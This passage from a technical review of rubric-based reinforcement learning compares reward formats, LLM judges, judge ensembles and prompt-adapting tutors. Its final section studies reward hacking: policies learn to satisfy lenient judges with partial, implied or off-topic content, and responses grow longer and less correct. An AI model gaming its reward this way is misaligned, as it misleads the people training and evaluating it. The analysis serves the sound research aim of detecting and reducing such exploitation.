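A qualitative example also shows a difference between the policies trained using the untrained and fine-tuned verifiers. Both policies had to write a child's party invitation in the voice of a dragon, with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained using the untrained verifier wrote the invitation, miscounted its exclamation marks and repeatedly rewrote the text, while the policy trained using the fine-tuned verifier wrote one clean invitation.

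However, the clean invitation contains ten exclamation marks, and its first paragraph has 34 words, though the user asked for about 50. The fine-tuned verifier apparently did more to reduce the policy's self-praise than to improve its counting.

### All-or-nothing and partial rewards

He and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with the fractional reward that Dash and colleagues used and with a hybrid that averages the two. The response about hikes, which met six of seven criteria, would earn 0 under the all-or-nothing reward, 0.86 under the fractional one and 0.43 under the hybrid. The table shows the results on AdvancedIF.

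| Reward | Complex single message | Several turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the other figures are questionable. The hybrid's three scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, so at least one of its numbers is wrong, and it may not have beaten the fractional reward. The fractional reward, oddly, appears to have made the policy 11 points worse on single messages but 13 points better on conversations. Those two scores may have been swapped, which would not change the average.

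The benchmark also favours the winning all-or-nothing reward, because both credit a response only if it meets every criterion. A benchmark that reported the share of criteria met might have ranked the rewards differently.

He et al. suggest that the strict reward trains the policy to meet every criterion instead of a subset. A small calculation supports this. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, and the verifier accepts 95% of the criteria a response meets and 30% of the criteria the response fails, with independent errors.

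| Criteria met | Average all-or-nothing reward | Average fractional reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The fractional reward rises by the same amount with each additional criterion a response meets, while the all-or-nothing reward rises mostly when the response meets the last one. The all-or-nothing reward also magnifies the verifier's mistakes, since a third of the responses that meet every criterion receive zero reward.

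A weaker policy may never meet every criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which an all-or-nothing reward gives such a policy almost nothing to learn from, but a fractional reward can give the same score to two responses that meet entirely different criteria. Its method trains a second model to predict which words in a response determined whether each criterion was met. It then adds an advantage for those words to the advantage for the whole response, so a violation in one sentence has less effect on the rest.

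Llama 4 Maverick passed about half of AdvancedIF before training, so most of its response groups probably contained both successes and failures. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) started from the smaller Qwen3-4B and about 900 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, and used the fractional reward. According to Surge AI, the policy's pass rate on held-out rubrics rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. If a policy meets each criterion independently with a probability of 57.9%, it meets all of ten criteria only 0.4% of the time, so an all-or-nothing reward would have been zero for nearly every response.

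Later methods use both kinds of reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, keeps the all-or-nothing rule for instruction following. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets it to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. An apology that never admits the delay would receive a reward of zero, however warm it was.

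*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a fixed reward per criterion lets a policy gain reward by meeting easy criteria while neglecting the one that matters. It proposes grouping related criteria and rewarding a group only when the response meets all of them.

### How accurate current judges are

Human verdicts are also useful for testing judges. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote all eight responses, which limits differences in style. Two annotators judged each response against each constraint unless a program could do so, and an inspector settled their disagreements.

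The researchers used these verdicts to build a preference graph for each instruction. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. For example, a warm but long apology and a cold but short one are unranked, because each meets a constraint that the other fails. Two annotators then reviewed each ranked pair, and the researchers kept the 71.2% that both considered correct and unambiguous.

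The table shows how well people and several judges did when given the list of constraints. Kendall's correlation is 1 if a judge ranks every pair as the graph does, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair. The people in the first row had not worked on the original labels.

| Judge | F1 on constraints met | F1 on constraints violated | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
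| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.609 would mean that Gemini-3-Pro ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably do better. But developers often choose small, cheap models as training judges, and those did worst. Dedicated reward models, which score whole responses without the list, reached a correlation of at most 0.133.

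The judges' main error was marking violated constraints as met. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would have an F1 score of about 0.85 on constraints met, roughly the same as Qwen-3-32B. When such a judge supplies the reward, the policy gets little signal to correct the violations that the judge misses.

Repeating the judgment helped only a little, so most of the two models' errors must be systematic. A majority vote over seven calls raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 and Qwen-3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.298, and nine calls were no better.

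Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style constraints and what Wen and colleagues call situation constraints, such as writing as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit these two types. Pan and colleagues also found that judges had trouble with personas, but their judges struggled with format too.

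Responses from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because they were better and more alike. A judge that is accurate enough at the start of training may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

### What human labels can settle

Human labels work well when a rule exists that the judge hasn't learned. In some IF-RewardBench instructions, the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. For example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single ones. Under the benchmark's rule, the system prompt takes precedence. When judges compared whole responses to such instructions, most did worse than chance, and GLM-4.6's correlation was −0.568. In two published examples, Gemini-3-Flash favored the user's request once and the system prompt once. Labels that follow the rule could teach a verifier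 to apply it every time.

Labels can also make a verifier consistent when no such rule exists. Suppose 60% of annotators would accept a certain apology as warm, and the verifier accepts it with probability $q$. Its expected agreement with a randomly chosen annotator is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. RIFL rewards its verifier for agreement of this kind, so the verifier should learn to accept such apologies every time. The random noise disappears from the policy's reward, and so does the fact that 40% of annotators disagreed.

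The verdict that remains may reflect the labelling rules more than the user's wishes. Wen and colleagues told their annotators to be strict and to fail a constraint for any omission. In the example about hikes, one criterion requires "1-3 brief paragraphs" about each hike. The annotator accepted the response because it has two paragraphs per hike, but did not mention whether they are brief. A verifier trained on many such labels might count paragraphs and ignore their length.

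The request for the dragon invitation is ambiguous. The user asks for the word "DRAGON" in capitals every time "except in the first paragraph", which could mean that capitals are forbidden there or only that they are optional. The clean invitation has "DRAGONS" in its first paragraph, so it fails under the first reading and passes under the second. An annotator's label would settle the verdict for training but wouldn't show which reading the user intended.

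High agreement among annotators does not rule out this problem. In IF-RewardBench, two annotators initially agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. At that rate, if their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every constraint for only about 64% of responses. A later check gave a kappa of 0.87, but those annotators had seen the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them. IF-RewardBench also removed ambiguous constraints before anyone labelled the responses.

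In AdvancedIF, the rubric records what the user meant because the same person wrote the prompt and the rubric. RIFL's training lacks this advantage because the generator writes the rubric from the prompt alone. If the prompt has two fair readings, the rubric may follow the one the user didn't intend, and even a perfectly accurate verifier would then enforce that reading.

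## The same rubric with a different judge or scoring format

He et al. improved their judge by training it on human verdicts. A developer without such verdicts can keep the rubric and change the judge or the format of its answers. In the main experiments on these changes, which used medical and scientific questions, a judge's accuracy poorly predicted how good the resulting policy was. This is partly because an accurate judge can give every response to a prompt the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

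### Ties and uniform groups

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measure this problem in two ways. The tie rate of a group of $m$ responses is the share of response pairs with equal rewards,

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}[r_a=r_b],$$

which they average over all groups. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

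In their example, six of eight responses have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. The six equal rewards make 15 of the 28 pairs ties, a tie rate of 53.6%. GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of +0.47, the response with 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the response with 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but doesn't learn which of the six is best.

Some ties come from the rubric's arithmetic. If one apology meets only the criterion on warmth, another meets only the criterion on length, and both criteria have equal weights, the two apologies get the same reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes weighting each verdict by how well its criterion separates strong responses from weak ones. This can break such ties, but it can also rank two responses differently from the developer's weights.

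### Three changes to the scoring format

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on the medical and science questions that Gunjal and colleagues released with rubrics. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, and the reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B. They tested each policy on two tests in the field it was trained on, which gives 16 comparisons for each change of format.

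In the default format, the judge assesses one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers true or false. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the average change in test score from this default in points (hundredths of the score).

| Change from the default | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | Comparisons improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | +0.4 | +1.1 | 10 of 16 |
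| Verdict before critique | +1.8 | +0.1 | 12 of 16 |
| Verdict without critique | +0.8 | −0.2 | 8 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | −1.2 | −0.4 | 6 of 16 |

Numeric ratings helped in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller judge. They lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings, because a judge can give a 7 and a 9 to two responses that would both pass.

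Of the three critique formats, the one that puts the verdict first gave the highest score in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including two ties. Almost all of the benefit came with the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

Batching, in which the judge assesses all the criteria in one call, takes less compute but usually did worse. It made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. In the worst case, when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on science, the uniform-group rate rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the score on held-out questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494. Pan and colleagues had also found that GPT-4.1 judged less accurately when it saw all the criteria together.

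Most of these effects are about as large as the variation between training runs. With the default format, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.3 to 0.8 points in 14 of the 16 settings, and 1.4 and 2.1 points in the other two. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, ratings from the smaller judge raised one policy's score from 0.371 to 0.400, but the standard deviation with ratings was 0.071. The gain on the same test was more reliable with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, where the score rose from 0.557 ± 0.007 to 0.589 ± 0.014.

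The counts are also weaker evidence than they look, because a fair coin gives at least ten heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time, and the 16 comparisons come from only eight training settings. In a smaller check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, ratings and putting the verdict first each did better on three of four tests, and batching did better on two.

Ties explain only part of these results. With the smaller judge, the default format had the lowest tie rate of the three critique formats in all four settings, yet putting the verdict first produced the better policy in all eight comparisons. In another setting, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, 38.8% of groups were uniform without a critique, compared with 6.2% in the default format, but the two policies scored about the same on HealthBench (0.262 without a critique and 0.261 with the default). These tie rates come from one run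 per setting, but they suggest that a policy can lose the training signal from many groups without visible harm if the remaining groups provide enough.

### How a less accurate judge can train a better policy

GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in all four settings when it gave ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts, but training on the ratings usually produced the better policy. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed responses, against labels from three stronger models. The accuracy figures for the two formats are not quite comparable, because a rating that is one point off still scores 0.9, while a wrong true-or-false verdict gets no partial credit.

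A less accurate judge can provide a more useful reward. Suppose four apologies deserve 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of 10 for warmth, and anything above 5 counts as warm. A true-or-false judge correctly passes all four, so its accuracy is 100%, but every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A second judge reverses the middle two, rating the apologies 9, 7, 8 and 6, and its accuracy is 95% by Zhang and colleagues' measure. Its advantages are +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34, which put five of the six pairs in the right order, so the policy learns to write warmer apologies.

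Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward ranks correctly, and reward variance as the variance of the reward over the responses the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on how far apart they are. If the average variance at the start of training is $V$, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

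$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time, however accurate the reward is.

They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that the policy can learn far more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from one that misranks almost every pair. This can happen because their measure of accuracy weights all pairs equally, including those with responses that the policy almost never produces. A reward can misrank those and still separate the few responses that matter during training. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some policies improved more with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward, because the imperfect model's reward had a higher variance. Accuracy still matters, since a policy that maximises an inaccurate reward may get worse at the task.

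GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so small score differences do not slow learning by themselves. However, random errors can easily outweigh these differences.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the policy, science questions and rubrics fixed and changed the judge. Most of their judges were probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response meets a criterion. They trained each probe on GPT-4o's verdicts. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses and the score of the policy trained with it, also graded by GPT-4o. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

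| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the most accurate judge produced the worst policy. The larger probes scored more responses near the limit of the scale, which left less variation within each group, and the researchers suggest this may explain the result. Alternatively, the larger probes may have been less accurate on the policy's own responses. The agreement scores were measured on reference answers and a different model's responses, and the researchers fitted a separate set of probes for training.

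*QUBRIC* (2026) also found little benefit from a larger judge. Policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge were about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a proprietary model, although the 235-billion-parameter judge produced slightly fewer uniform groups.

To choose a judge, a developer should have each candidate score several of the policy's own responses to each prompt, then check that the scores differ and that people or a stronger judge agree with the ranking. A low tie rate alone is not enough, because random errors also break ties.

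### Strict, neutral and lenient rules

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a verdict depends on how strictly the judge reads a criterion. They gave the judge the same response and criterion with three prompts. The neutral prompt was the one used in training. The conservative prompt told the judge to pass a requirement only if the response directly shows it is met, and to fail it if the support is indirect or ambiguous. The permissive prompt told the judge to accept reasonable support from the response as a whole.

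Suppose a criterion requires an apology to admit that the parcel was late, and the apology says, "You should have had your order on Monday." The conservative rule would probably fail this sentence and the permissive rule pass it. The criterion is vague about how explicit the admission must be.

The researchers call the share of response–criterion pairs with the same verdict under all three rules "decision-rule robustness". For ratings, the measure is one minus the gap between the highest and lowest rating, as a fraction of the scale. If $v_c$, $v_n$ and $v_p$ are the three verdicts or ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the robustness of one pair is

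$$1-\big(\max(v_c,v_n,v_p)-\min(v_c,v_n,v_p)\big).$$

Of the three critique formats, putting the verdict first was the most robust in seven of eight settings. Ratings were more robust than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight, while batching reduced robustness in six. The advantage of ratings may come mostly from how robustness is measured. A judge that moves from 7 to 6 under a stricter rule loses only 0.1, while one that switches from true to false loses 1, although the two changes can have the same effect in GRPO.

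The more robust formats usually produced better policies, but the formats also differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues used only the neutral prompt in training, so their results don't show what the policy would have learned under a stricter or more lenient rule.

### Five judges and one set of rubrics

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters when the rubrics stay the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges, each of which read the rubric and gave an overall rating. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five judges, also evaluated the trained policies. To check for bias, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, grade most of the policies' responses again.

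| Training judge | HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4o-mini (95% interval) | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 (0.246–0.267) | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 (0.286–0.307) | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 (0.299–0.320) | 0.290 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 (0.312–0.332) | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 (0.328–0.349) | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 (0.329–0.349) | 0.308 |

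The model trained with the best judge scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained with the worst. This difference is about as large as the 3.9 points gained by training with the worst judge instead of not training. The bootstrap intervals cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation between training runs.

The results also depended on the evaluator. With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges scored the same. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the DeepSeek-trained policy was 2.4 points ahead, and the score of another policy, trained with the larger GPT-4o as judge, fell from 0.335 to 0.285. Policies trained with OpenAI's models as judges apparently gained some of their reward by matching scoring preferences that GPT-4o-mini shares.

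Training also made the policy's responses longer, by an amount that varied with the judge. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the untrained policy's responses averaged 1,610 characters, and 4% reached 4,000 characters. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the average was 4,742 characters, and 97% reached 4,000. The share reaching 4,000 was 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 16% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. This test limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and the GPT-OSS-trained policy scored 0.208, below the untrained policy's 0.266. In the main test, which allowed 8,192 tokens, the GPT-OSS-trained policy had scored 0.322.

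The extra length was unnecessary with at least one judge, GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers added a length penalty to its reward, the average response length fell from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. *QUBRIC* reports a similar problem with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models as the judge, which rewarded longer responses and caused more of them to reach the token limit. This bias would work against an instruction such as "write a brief apology".

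### Combining two judges

No judge was best on every kind of medical question, so Liu and colleagues tried using two at once. Simply averaging the scores from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did not help, as the trained policy scored 0.307, between the results of training with each judge alone. They then developed RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), which weights the judges by confidence and ignores responses on which they disagree strongly.

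For the confidence weights, each judge $j$ rates a response from 1 to 5, and the trainer reads the probability $p_j(k)$ that it gives to each rating $k$. As in Lee and colleagues' method, these probabilities give an expected rating, $E_j$. The variance and the confidence are

$$V_j=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E_j)^2p_j(k),\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+V_j},$$

and the reward is the weighted average, rescaled by the top rating:

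$$r=\frac15\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Suppose one judge is certain of a 2, and the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 2 and 3, and their confidences are 1 and 0.5. The average weighted by confidence is 2.33, which is closer to the certain judge's rating than the plain average of 2.5 is.

Confidence weighting does not help when two judges are confident and disagree. RaRE therefore measures the disagreement on each response as

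$$d=\frac{\max_j E_j-\min_j E_j}{5-1}.$$

On medical questions, if $d$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 0.30 (ratings more than 1.2 points apart), the trainer replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the kept responses. This makes the response's advantage zero, so the response has no direct effect on the policy.

One question in the training logs was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential rubric item required the response to state that they should not, but the response concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the response an expected rating of 4.99, while a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, gave it 1.96. If each judge split its probability between the two nearest ratings, their confidences were 0.99 and 0.96, and the weighted reward was 0.70. If the group's other responses had averaged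 0.60, training would have made this wrong answer more likely. But $d$ was 0.76, so RaRE dropped the response.

The rubric was clear in this case, and GPT-4o-mini failed to apply it. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern across four runs with these two judges. RaRE dropped 25% of responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped responses. Most of the large disagreements therefore came from a difference in strictness. If that difference were the same for every response, subtracting each judge's average within a group would cancel it, but RaRE compares the ratings before this subtraction and may drop responses unnecessarily. It also discards the stricter judge's correct objections, so the wrong answer about the bone marrow is neither rewarded nor penalized.

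The table shows the HealthBench results with the two evaluators. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 0.338 and 0.332.

| Reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average | 0.307 | |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

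The full method scored highest with both evaluators, beating the best single judge by 2.5 points with GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 points with GLM-5.3-Flash. Dropping cases where DeepSeek and Gemini disagreed, without using confidence weights, beat DeepSeek alone only when GPT-4o-mini was the evaluator. Judge calls for one run cost $4.46 with the full method, compared with $18.42 with GPT-4o as the only judge.

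The contribution of each part is uncertain. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which responses to drop, the policy scored 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without dropping. In a test with DeepSeek and Gemini, dropping 2% of responses lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while dropping 5% raised it to 0.330. That swing is more likely to come from chance differences between training runs than from dropping slightly more responses. If runs do vary by several points, the lead of 2.5 points could be partly luck.

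The researchers trained models on science questions with five random seeds and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test that a program can grade. Models trained with the full method scored 0.412 and those trained with the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. RaRE also cannot detect an error that both judges in a pair make.

### When the prompt leaves nothing to separate

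*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies ties in instruction following. When a prompt is too easy or too hard for the policy, its responses all succeed or all fail. Changing the judge or scoring format then can't reveal a real difference in quality, so the researchers changed the prompts instead.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on about 4,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Qwen3-8B was both the training judge and the "tutor". Before each pass through the data, the tutor compared two of the policy's responses to each prompt. If both were strong and nearly interchangeable, it added one constraint to the prompt and one or two matching criteria to the rubric. Otherwise it left the prompt unchanged.

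One prompt was for a friendly e-mail welcoming an employee back to work and explaining that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. All eight responses scored 100 out of 100. The tutor then added a requirement to name the specific company policy. The average on the original criteria alone fell to 92.5, and the standard deviation rose from 0 to 14.9.

This example also shows the risk that a constraint will create differences in reward by making the request less clear. The user never gave the policy's name, so the response could not supply it without inventing one. The response that the researchers present as successful used the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]", which one judge might accept and another reject. Such cases may be uncommon, since two other models judged that 94–97% of this tutor's constraints were factually correct and referred only to things in the prompt.

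The table gives the main results. The FollowBench figure is the share of responses that meet every constraint, and the AdvancedIF figure covers only single messages with many instructions. The average also includes the share of individual constraints met on FollowBench and AdvancedIF.

| Training | FollowBench | AdvancedIF | InFoBench | Average of five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 13.1 | 72.3 | 49.1 |
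| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 38.6 | 14.0 | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the policy | 39.6 | 13.9 | 74.2 | 51.0 |
| Prompts adapted by the tutor | 40.9 | 15.1 | 73.6 | 52.0 |

The tutor added about 1.5 points to the average. The standard errors for the two policies were 0.2 to 0.3 points, calculated from five evaluations of each trained policy. Each policy was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The gain was also 1.5 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the evaluator.

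Adding constraints to randomly chosen prompts produced much of the gain. When Kim and colleagues did this to 28% of prompts, the average over three main measures rose from 42.0 to 42.8. It reached 43.2 when the tutor selected about the same share of prompts, but only 42.1 when every prompt was given a constraint.

Before the tutor changed anything, all eight responses had the same score on only 91 of 3,891 prompts (2.3%). The tied score was 100 on 84 of those prompts and was never 0, so partial credit on a 100-point scale had apparently prevented ties on prompts that are too hard, at least for these everyday requests. Near-ties were much more common, with a standard deviation below 3 points on a quarter of the prompts. On those prompts, inconsistent judging could easily determine which responses the policy learns from.

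Prompts also become too easy as policies improve. In its first pass, the tutor changed 8% of prompts for a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, 26% for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 41% for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Prompts that let a judge distinguish between enough responses at the start of training may therefore let it distinguish between too few later.

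## Loosely worded criteria and how policies exploit them

Suppose a criterion reads "apologises and gives a new delivery date", and the judge passes a reply that only apologises. If the judge does this every time, the policy earns no extra reward on this criterion for adding the date. Experiments with ordinary LLM judges show that policies learn such shortcuts, and that some come from the judge and others from the rubric.

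### The same rubric, graded twice

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the policy's responses during training, but its grades did not affect the policy.

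The researchers call the training judge's score the proxy reward and the panel's score the reference reward. Both scores use the same responses, rubrics and grading prompt, so any gap between them comes from the judges. They call this source of divergence verifier failure, which occurs when the training judge passes a criterion that the panel marks as unmet. The other source is a limitation of the rubric, which may omit something important. To look for omissions, they had the panel compare responses without the rubric.

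With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the proxy reward kept rising while the reference reward levelled off. The policy did improve at first on medical prompts, where the reference reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 before slipping to 0.360 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The researchers report that it lost 25% of its gain, but their scores show a loss of about 20%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

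To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N$ be 1 if the training judge passes a criterion that it failed at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With criterion weights $w$, the exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

the weighted share of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejects.

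| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical result for GPT-4o-mini was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

These rates are this high, even though the judges agreed with the panel's majority on 83% (GPT-4o-mini) and 92% (GPT-OSS-120B) of medical criteria before training, because the untrained policy met only about 30% of the criteria. False positives made up 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts, and false negatives 6.8%. If 30% of criteria are met, GPT-4o-mini passes 33.5% of all criteria, and almost a third of those passes are wrong. By the same calculation, 15% of GPT-OSS-120B's passes are wrong.

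The rise in the exploitation rate during training is harder to interpret, because as the policy runs out of real improvements, mistakes will make up a larger share of the newly passed criteria even if their number stays the same. The fall in HealthBench scores is therefore better evidence of harm than the exploitation rate alone.

The panel also makes mistakes. Its members had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails) of 79.7 to 80.9 against medical experts' verdicts, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because all three panel members must reject a criterion. But GPT-OSS-120B may sometimes be right when it disagrees with the panel.

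### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as newly met and the panel unanimously disagreed. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each disagreement in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into three categories. The examples below, one for each category, are invented.

| Failure | Criterion | Response that the judge passes | Share of cases |
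|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion counts as the whole | Apologises for the delay and gives a new delivery date | "We're very sorry your parcel is late." | 36.0% |
| Implied content counts as stated | States that the company will refund the delivery fee | "We'll make sure you don't lose out." | 34.6% |
| A related topic counts as the required one | Explains why this parcel was late | "Deliveries can take longer in December." | 29.4% |

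The first failure is mainly the judge's error. The grading prompt given to every judge allowed a pass only if the response met all parts of a criterion, so "apologises and gives a date" clearly required both. But one item was enough for lists beginning with "such as", "for example" or "including", and this exception makes some criteria unclear. "Gives the delivery details, including the date and the carrier" might require both details or offer them as examples.

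Wording matters more in the second failure, because the prompt had no general rule on whether an implied statement counts. In the example, the verb "states" should rule out an implied statement, so a judge that passes the response has ignored the verb. If the criterion said "makes clear that the customer will get the fee back", two careful people could disagree about whether the same response meets it.

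Whether the third failure is a judging error depends on how specific the criterion is. "Explains why this parcel was late" clearly excludes a general remark about December deliveries, so a judge that accepts the remark is wrong. The looser "Addresses the cause of the delay" might allow it.

The data can't show exactly how many cases came from unclear wording and how many from weak judging. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many cases as GPT-OSS-120B with the same rubrics and grading prompt, so unclear wording alone can't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. But the mix of failures was nearly the same for both judges. If weak judging caused the first failure and wording caused the second, the stronger judge should have reduced the first more. The classification prompt also favoured blaming the judge, because it told GPT-5.4 to explain why the judge "was fooled" and to begin its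 answer with "The verifier failed because it".

Clearer wording can help even when the judge is at fault. If a developer splits the apology and the date into two criteria, no judge can give full credit for half the work.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare final responses from the medical policy trained by GPT-OSS-120B with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

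The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

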